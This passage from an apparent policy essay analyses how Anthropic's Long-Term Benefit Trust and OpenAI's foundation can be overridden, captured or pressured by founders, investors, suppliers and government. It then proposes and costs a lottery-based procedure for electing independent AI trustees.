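Ben & Jerry's shows why an investor might want this protection. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Seven American states pulled almost $1 billion in pension money out of Unilever, according to Fortune. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. He somewhat overstated their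 power, since Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee in 2022 over the board's objections.

The share of votes needed for Anthropic's override is less clear. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, found that the early rules required 75% of the voting power, or a different combination of stockholder groups. The general threshold later rose to 85%, and holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock also had to agree. Accounts differ on when the rules changed.

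In early October 2026, loops found no stockholder override in the company's certificate of incorporation. Turning the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops inferred that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Critics had complained about this secrecy since 2024. They feared that a few large investors, such as Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes to overrule the trustees. If the trustees knew that, they might avoid any decision the investors disliked, even if the investors never used the override. Not all the critics wanted to abolish the override, but they wanted Anthropic to publish the numbers.

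### The founders' 50.1 percent

The 2026 stock offering shifted much of this power from outside investors to insiders. Anthropic told investors that its strategic business partners would hold mostly non-voting shares, so they have little voting power against the founders' 50.1%. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Suppose an amendment needed 85% of all general votes. Other stockholders have only 49.9%, so they could not pass it alone, but the founders could pass it with about 70% of the other votes. This arrangement would protect the trust well against impatient investors but poorly against the founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

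The founders' share also decides most stockholder proposals, and selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting stockholders, according to Popular AI. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

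KSL reports that the filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, since they built the company around that mission and public stockholders would probably care more about profit. But the founders are the people whose judgement a steward most needs to be able to question, and nobody outside the company chose them.

KSL adds that the company has planned for the disappearance of the trust's special stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If that stock disappeared, the directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose, but the company would lose the one stockholder whose only job is to replace them if they don't.

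### Seats that nobody fills

The trust can also lose power without any amendment. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board, and its appointees then held four of the seven seats. If loops is right about which directors the trust chose, that majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps resigned, leaving the vacancy described earlier.

The trust has also been slow to fill its own seats. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and both seats stayed empty for more than a year. The delays may have happened because good candidates are scarce and many have conflicts of interest. But a company that preferred a weak trust would benefit from the same delays, so the rules should set a deadline of perhaps ninety days, after which someone else makes the appointment.

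### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Stewards who resist investors and founders may still face pressure from a government. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to exclude a supplier from military work.

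In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

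Stewards need some influence over a model after its sale to enforce limits on how customers use it, but the court treated such influence as a danger. A developer with weak stewards might therefore look like a safer supplier.

The government's position also has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not a trustee, and an army can't rely on a tool that a private company might restrict during a war. Stewards can reduce this conflict by publishing the limits on how the company's models are used before it signs a contract, so that a customer who objects can buy from someone else, but they can't prevent a government from punishing the company for having limits at all.

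### Five questions about any steward body

| Question | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can amend its charter? | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Its own directors, with state attorneys general supervising it as a charity |
| Who pays and informs it? | Mainly the company | It owns 26% of the company, and most of its directors sit on the company's board |
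| Can it dismiss executives? | Only through the directors it elects, a majority when its seats are full | Only through the company's directors, all of whom it appoints |
| Would staff and suppliers obey? | Untested | They refused in 2023 |
| Who can sue to enforce its rights? | The company and some large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement | Mainly state attorneys general |

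**Amendment.** A body's powers are only as secure as the rule for changing them. The executives it oversees should not hold most of the votes on a change. Any amendment the stewards oppose could require approval from an outside party, such as a court. Such an amendment should also take effect only after about a year, so that a company cannot abolish its overseers during a dispute.

Anthropic's trustees can ask the company for anything reasonably appropriate to their purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, the company may refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Those exceptions are sensible, but trustees can't ask for a worrying test result that they don't know exists, so a steward body needs a guaranteed budget and a few technical staff of its own with direct access to the company's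 safety tests.

OpenAI's foundation has more money of its own, but that money grows with the value of the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Anthropic's trust can't fire the chief executive itself. If its four directors refused, it would have to replace some of them. The nominating committee's power over the "designated" seat also covers removals. If the trust alleges no misconduct, the committee can send the decision to the employees, according to 凤凰网. If the employees sided with the company, the trust would freely control only three of the seven seats. Anthropic's rules in effect give employees a small part of the power that OpenAI's staff seized in 2023.

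Even a firm majority on the board might not hear about a dangerous release in time. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to leave release decisions to the board.

**Obedience.** Staff are more likely to accept a dismissal if they know the grounds for it beforehand. Stewards should publish those grounds, keep an agreed successor ready, and explain a dismissal on the day it happens as fully as the law allows. They should also ask how much a pause would cost the staff, because employees with most of their savings in the company's shares have a strong reason to oppose one.

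Suppliers are harder to win over, because several of them are also lenders and investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. The financing consists of up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google could tie $30 billion of its own funding to revenue targets.

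So a board that stopped selling a model for safety reasons might miss those targets just when it needed the money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had about $131 billion on hand before the offering and expected to keep $117 billion from it. Together, these sums would cover less than a third of the commitments. Most of the rest has to come from future sales or borrowing, so suppliers can make a long pause very expensive even without a vote.

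A developer could reduce this pressure with contracts that suspend revenue targets and postpone some payments if the stewards halt a release. Suppliers would charge for these terms, and outsiders could use the price to estimate roughly how likely the suppliers thought a halt was.

**Enforcement.** Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue if somebody broke its terms. Delaware law therefore lets the trust agreement name enforcers. Under Anthropic's agreement, these are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Being an employee or a member of the public doesn't give someone that right. The trustees can presumably sue to protect their own voting rights, but they would need money for lawyers who don't also work for the company.

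Stockholders can also sue directors for ignoring a public benefit corporation's stated purpose. Delaware requires them to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company valued at $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion, so the stock market listing made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. It would still be hard to win, because courts generally defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. The experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

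An attorney general would be a better enforcer than a stockholder, because the office has its own lawyers and doesn't profit from a higher share price. But attorneys general are politicians and may hesitate to sue a large employer in their own state. The trust agreement could give the same right to a second enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a consumer organisation, and set aside money for its legal costs.

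## A worked procedure for a nine-member AI trust

The procedure below combines the steps described so far. It is an illustration that nobody has run, and most of its numbers are guesses. A trust of nine stewards elects most of a frontier developer's board. Every two years, the trust fills three of its own seats for single six-year terms. One seat goes to someone with technical knowledge of AI, and the other two go to people from fields such as law, auditing and medicine.

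Nine members is slightly small for an AI trust. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) reports that most company ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. Smaller boards find it easier to agree, but one member's conflict of interest matters more. A larger trust would be hard to fill because there is a shortage of independent technical people.

### From 400 applicants to three trustees

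1. An independent office takes nominations from outside institutions and holds an open call. The developer may describe the work but may not propose anyone.
2. The office checks each candidate's employment, funding and shares. Candidates must also accept a two-year ban on working for developers after they leave.
3. Candidates sit a supervised half-day test. The markers don't know whose answers they are reading, and the office fixes the pass mark beforehand.
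4. The company's side, the governing party, the main opposition party and civil society each strike one technical and two general candidates. The office opens all four lists together.
5. A public draw picks twelve finalists from the remaining names. The office publishes who they are and invites evidence about them.
6. The office invites 45 people to a hotel from a separate pool of about 500, collects their phones, and draws 15 of them as electors. Nobody in this pool can be a candidate.
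7. The electors have five days to read the files and interview the finalists. They vote yes or no on all twelve at once, in secret, and a finalist needs ten approvals. If more finalists reach ten than there are seats, a draw decides among them.

| Stage | Technical | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply or accept a nomination | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Pass the conflict check | 18 | 150 | 168 |
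| Pass the test | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Remain after the strikes | 11 | 97 | 108 |
| Become finalists | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Become trustees | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The technical column shrinks so sharply because it uses the middle estimate from earlier, in which only 12% of people who know frontier AI well are free of ties to the industry and would accept limits on later jobs. The four technical strikes remove more than a quarter of the list, which is uncomfortably high. At least ten names should always remain, so if fewer than fourteen people pass the test, nobody gets a technical strike that year. Candidates who pass but don't win stay on the list, which should have about 25 technical names by the second election.

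The procedure draws finalists by lot mainly because 15 people can't properly study 108 candidates in five days. The draw also means a company can't know in advance which candidates are worth promoting to the electors.

### The chance of capturing the electors

Suppose a company has secretly won over a share q of a large elector pool. The chance that at least k of the 15 electors belong to it is

P(at least k) = the sum, for i from k to 15, of C(15, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(15 − i)

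C(15, i) is the number of ways to pick i people from 15. For a company with 20% of the pool, the chance of exactly ten captured electors is 3,003 × 0.2^10 × 0.8^5, or about 0.0101%. Adding the chances of eleven to fifteen gives a 0.0113% chance of at least ten.

| Share of the pool captured | At least 10 (can choose the winners) | At least 8 (a majority) | At least 6 (can block everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
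| 10% | Under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 5% | 28% |
| 40% | 3% | 21% | 60% |

The column for ten electors makes the design look safer than it is, because it assumes that no honest elector would ever approve the company's candidate. A sensible company would back someone respectable. If it controls eight electors, it needs only two of the other seven to approve its candidate. If each of those seven has a 30% chance of doing so, the company will get the votes it needs about two times in three.

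The same assumption changes the calculation. A finalist whom each honest elector has a 30% chance of approving will reach ten approvals 0.4% of the time if nobody is captured. If the company has captured 20% of the pool, the chance rises to 7%, and at 40% it is 34%. The finalist might still lose the last draw to others who reached ten, and the company's critics may already have struck its most obvious friends. Even so, the vote protects much less well against a plausible candidate with a little bought support than it does against a bad candidate with bought support, where its protection is good.

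### Why a higher threshold makes blocking easier

If a candidate needs ten of 15 votes to win, six electors can block every candidate, and if the threshold rises to twelve, four can. Each vote added to the threshold reduces the number of electors needed to block by one, because the two numbers always add up to 16.

| Approvals needed | Company can win: 20% captured | Company can win: 40% captured | Company can block: 20% captured | Company can block: 40% captured |
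|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 21% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% | 6% | 60% |
| 12 | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 35% | 91% |

Ten seems a reasonable compromise. Electing a captured trustee is the more serious failure because the trustee stays for six years, while a blocked vote only delays the election by a few weeks. With twelve, though, even a small captured share or a few stubborn honest people could regularly stop the election. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too high a majority can bias a board towards inaction, and the same is true of an electorate.

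If the electors haven't filled every seat after five days, any finalist who has already won keeps the seat, and the office replaces all 15 electors by drawing new ones. If three groups in a row fail, a lottery among everyone still on the list, not just the finalists, fills the remaining seats. On the strict assumption that everyone votes with their own side, three groups in a row would fail about 0.02% of the time with 20% of the pool captured, 2% of the time with 30%, and 18% with 40%.

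The lottery gives the company little reason to hold out. If a quarter of the people on the list are friendly to it, blocking three groups gets it a friendly trustee only a quarter of the time. Lowering the threshold to eight after a few failures would be simpler, but it would repeat John Paul II's mistake with the conclave, because a company with eight captured electors would wait for the threshold to drop.

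Some deadlocks will reflect the electors' honest judgment. If six electors think none of the finalists can stand up to the company, a new group may well agree, and the lottery will then choose somebody no elector has approved. The conflict check, the test and the strikes have to come before the vote so that even this person has cleared all three.

### Compared with co-optation and government appointment

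The closest existing alternative is a five-member body that chooses its own successors, like Anthropic's trust. If the company has an independent 20% chance of capturing each seat, the chance that it captures at least three is about 6%. If the chance per seat is 40%, the chance of capturing at least three rises to 32%. Three captured trustees can then fill every later vacancy, so a company that gains a majority once can keep it.

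In the design above, the company has to win at least two separate elections to get five of the nine seats, and capturing the trustees doesn't help it capture the next electors. If 40% of the elector pool is captured, a quarter of the candidates are friendly to the company, and everyone votes with their own side, the company's chance of holding a majority after three elections is about 2%. Friendly candidates who seem plausible would raise that figure, but they would also help a company under co-optation.

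| | Co-optation by five trustees | Government appointment | Electors drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a company must win over | Three known trustees | A president or minister, and sometimes legislators | Ten of 15 people whose names it doesn't know |
| Fastest route to a majority | Under a year | Two years, if three of nine seats come up every two years | Two years |
| Who can correct a bad result | The captured trustees | Voters, at the next election | The next group of electors |

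Anthropic's trust shows how fast a small body can change. Between January and October 2026 it appointed Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs, and three appointments are enough to make a majority of five. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Electors would also be taking that gamble, but on three people at a time.

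Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members, since a company that kept that power could gradually change the board's direction. That is a good argument against letting the company choose, but not against using outside electors. Sitting trustees do have the advantage of knowing what the trust lacks, so before each open call they could publish a short statement of the skills they need, without naming anyone.

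People in the industry usually underrate government appointment. Voters can punish a president who appoints industry friends, and legislators can question the nominees in public. Appointment is also quick and cheap. But a company would have to influence only one office. Three seats come up every two years, so a government with a four-year term would fill six of the nine. Staggered terms would therefore delay a takeover by one government but not prevent it. The government is also a customer of the developers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it may want weaker limits than the trustees do. Giving the governing party and the opposition an equal number of strikes seems better than letting one politician choose every trustee.

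### Packing the pool

Suppose a company quietly encourages dozens of friendly academics and lawyers to apply for the general seats. If 30 of the 97 names left after the strikes are friendly, there is about a 99.9% chance that the draw will produce at least two independent general finalists, so the electors can fill both seats with independent people. If 68 are friendly, that chance falls to 75%.

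The conflict check should catch this attack. A group whose share rises from one stage to the next is the sign that it has failed. If people linked to one funder make up 20% of the applicants but 45% of those who pass the check, someone should review the applications the office rejected. The office should publish the shares by employer, main funder and research group at every stage.

A company could also pack the elector pool, which would do more damage because the electors make the final choice. No institution should supply more than 5% of the pool, or 25 of its 500 members. A company would then need every nominee from at least four institutions to be loyal to control 100 members, and from at least eight to control 200.

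### Paying electors after the draw

The main defences are drawing the electors inside the hotel and sealing their votes. If these fail and the 15 names leak a week before the vote, the company has about a 30% chance of winning over each elector, as estimated earlier. It would then have a 28% chance of being able to block every candidate, but only a 0.4% chance of controlling ten votes.

A leak is therefore more likely to show up as an unexplained deadlock than as a surprising winner. One deadlock would not prove a leak, but two or three in a row, together with logged attempts at contact, would justify an investigation before the office draws anybody else. For two years afterwards, an auditor should also check whether electors received jobs or grants from the company, its investors or its suppliers.

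### Offering jobs to trustees

A company might wait until the trustees are elected and then court them. The two-year ban on later jobs should guard against this, and the audit at the end of each term is a second check. Staggered terms also help, because only three of the nine trustees are in their last two years, when a future job is most tempting, at any time. A company that tempted all three would still need two others for a majority. All of Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are always within a year of the end of their terms.

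A direct move like Cuéllar's would break the rule, so the signs to watch for are less obvious. A trustee might resign early without a clear reason, or a former trustee might join a charity that just received a large donation from one of the company's founders. A trustee who begins to side with the managers in the fifth year may have learned something or be looking for work, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board should not be able to remove members for their substantive decisions, which is another reason for the auditors to examine contacts and payments rather than votes.

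The independent office is probably a better target for corruption than the candidates, electors or trustees, because it handles every list. No step in the procedure fully solves this, but the trust could ask several national audit bodies and large non-profit election organisers to qualify, then draw one by lot to run each election and another to check it. A company that had corrupted one of these organisations would not know when that organisation would be drawn.

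### Time and cost

An election would take about eight months. Applications might need two months and conflict checks another two. The test would take about a month, the strikes and the draw of finalists another, and collecting evidence a third. That leaves a month for the vote and any new groups of electors. Anthropic's board took a year to find its first five trustees, so this isn't especially slow.

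| Item | Cost per election |
|---|---|
| Checking 400 applicants | $0.8 million |
| Setting, holding and marking the test | $0.7 million |
| Keeping the elector pool up to date | $0.5 million |
| Hotel, security and pay for electors | $0.9 million |
| The office, the auditor and lawyers | $1.1 million |
| Total | $4.0 million |

The election would cost $2 million a year, and the trustees would cost more. According to Schuett and colleagues, the police-equipment company Axon paid members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, while members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. At $400,000 each, nine AI trustees would cost $3.6 million a year. Payments to former trustees during their two-year wait would add $1.2 million, and ten technical staff perhaps $5 million.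 Including the election, the total is about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of one per cent of a $1.5 trillion valuation.

Getting good people to give up their time is harder. For each election, about 170 candidates must sit a test and 45 possible electors must leave their families for up to a week, and nearly all of them will receive only a fee in return.

### Sudden vacancies

A trust can't wait eight months to replace a trustee who dies or resigns in the middle of a crisis, so each group of electors should leave a list of reserves. These would be the finalists who reached ten approvals but lost the last draw, in an order drawn by lot. The list would be secret, so a company that lured a trustee away would not know who came next. When a seat became empty, the office would recheck the next person for conflicts of interest and seat them within days for the rest of the term.

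If there is no suitable reserve, the office could draw new electors within thirty days and let them choose from people who have already passed the test. The remaining trustees should never fill the seat themselves, even temporarily, because a company could then create emergencies to use the exception.

Several trustees might also leave together. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned after the company announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without consulting them. If five or more of the nine AI trustees resigned, too few would remain to meet the quorum of five needed for a vote. The directors the trustees had elected should stay in office until reserves or new trustees arrived, and the company should gain no power over those board seats in the meantime.

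The trust also needs to be able to meet quickly. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can't respond properly to emergencies if it can hold special meetings only at the company's request. Any two trustees should be able to call a video meeting at a few hours' notice.

The first election is the most dangerous because all nine seats are empty. If one group of 15 electors filled them and the company had captured 40% of the pool, it would have a 3% chance of winning the entire trust. If three separate groups each filled three seats, the company would need to control two groups to get a majority, and its chance of doing so would fall to 0.3%. A draw would then give three of the new trustees terms of two years, three of them four years, and three the full six.

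### What a charter could adopt now

A company could introduce most of this without new laws. Anthropic created the trust's special stock by amending its charter when it raised money in 2023. An earlier version of the trust had appeared in its 2021 investment documents, and the company spent the time in between testing the legal structure, so a new design could also take a year or two to write.

Anthropic's current documents contain some similar features. KSL reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists. Companies once used staggered terms to stop hostile takeovers, and the reason for using them here is much the same, although most large American companies now elect every director annually. Anthropic's stock market filing also describes a special class of employee stock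 that has no economic value but carries votes on a few limited matters. A charter could give electors a similarly narrow power.

The trustees could begin before an amendment. They could publish their trust agreement, announce vacancies openly, and ask an independent group of electors to recommend someone. They should be careful about promising always to accept the recommendation, because trustees usually can't delegate their judgement unless the trust agreement lets them, but they could promise to explain any refusal publicly. OpenAI's foundation could do the same for its own directors.

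Binding changes are harder to make. Stokel-Walker reports that altering Anthropic's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. In practice, the founders would have to support a procedure that removed the company's influence over the trust. They might do so to reassure customers or governments, but a company that most needed independent trustees would be the least likely to agree.

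The remaining safeguards would require legislation. A charter can't stop rival developers from hiring former trustees, or give the office access to tax records for its conflict checks. It can make a bribed elector return the fee, but only the state can send someone to prison, and laws against bribery in private organisations vary considerably by jurisdiction. A law could make it a crime to pay or threaten an elector, whoever employs them, and give electors the right to take leave from work, as jurors can. It could also require a court's approval before a company weakens its trust, since the founders who adopted the procedure could otherwise repeal it later.
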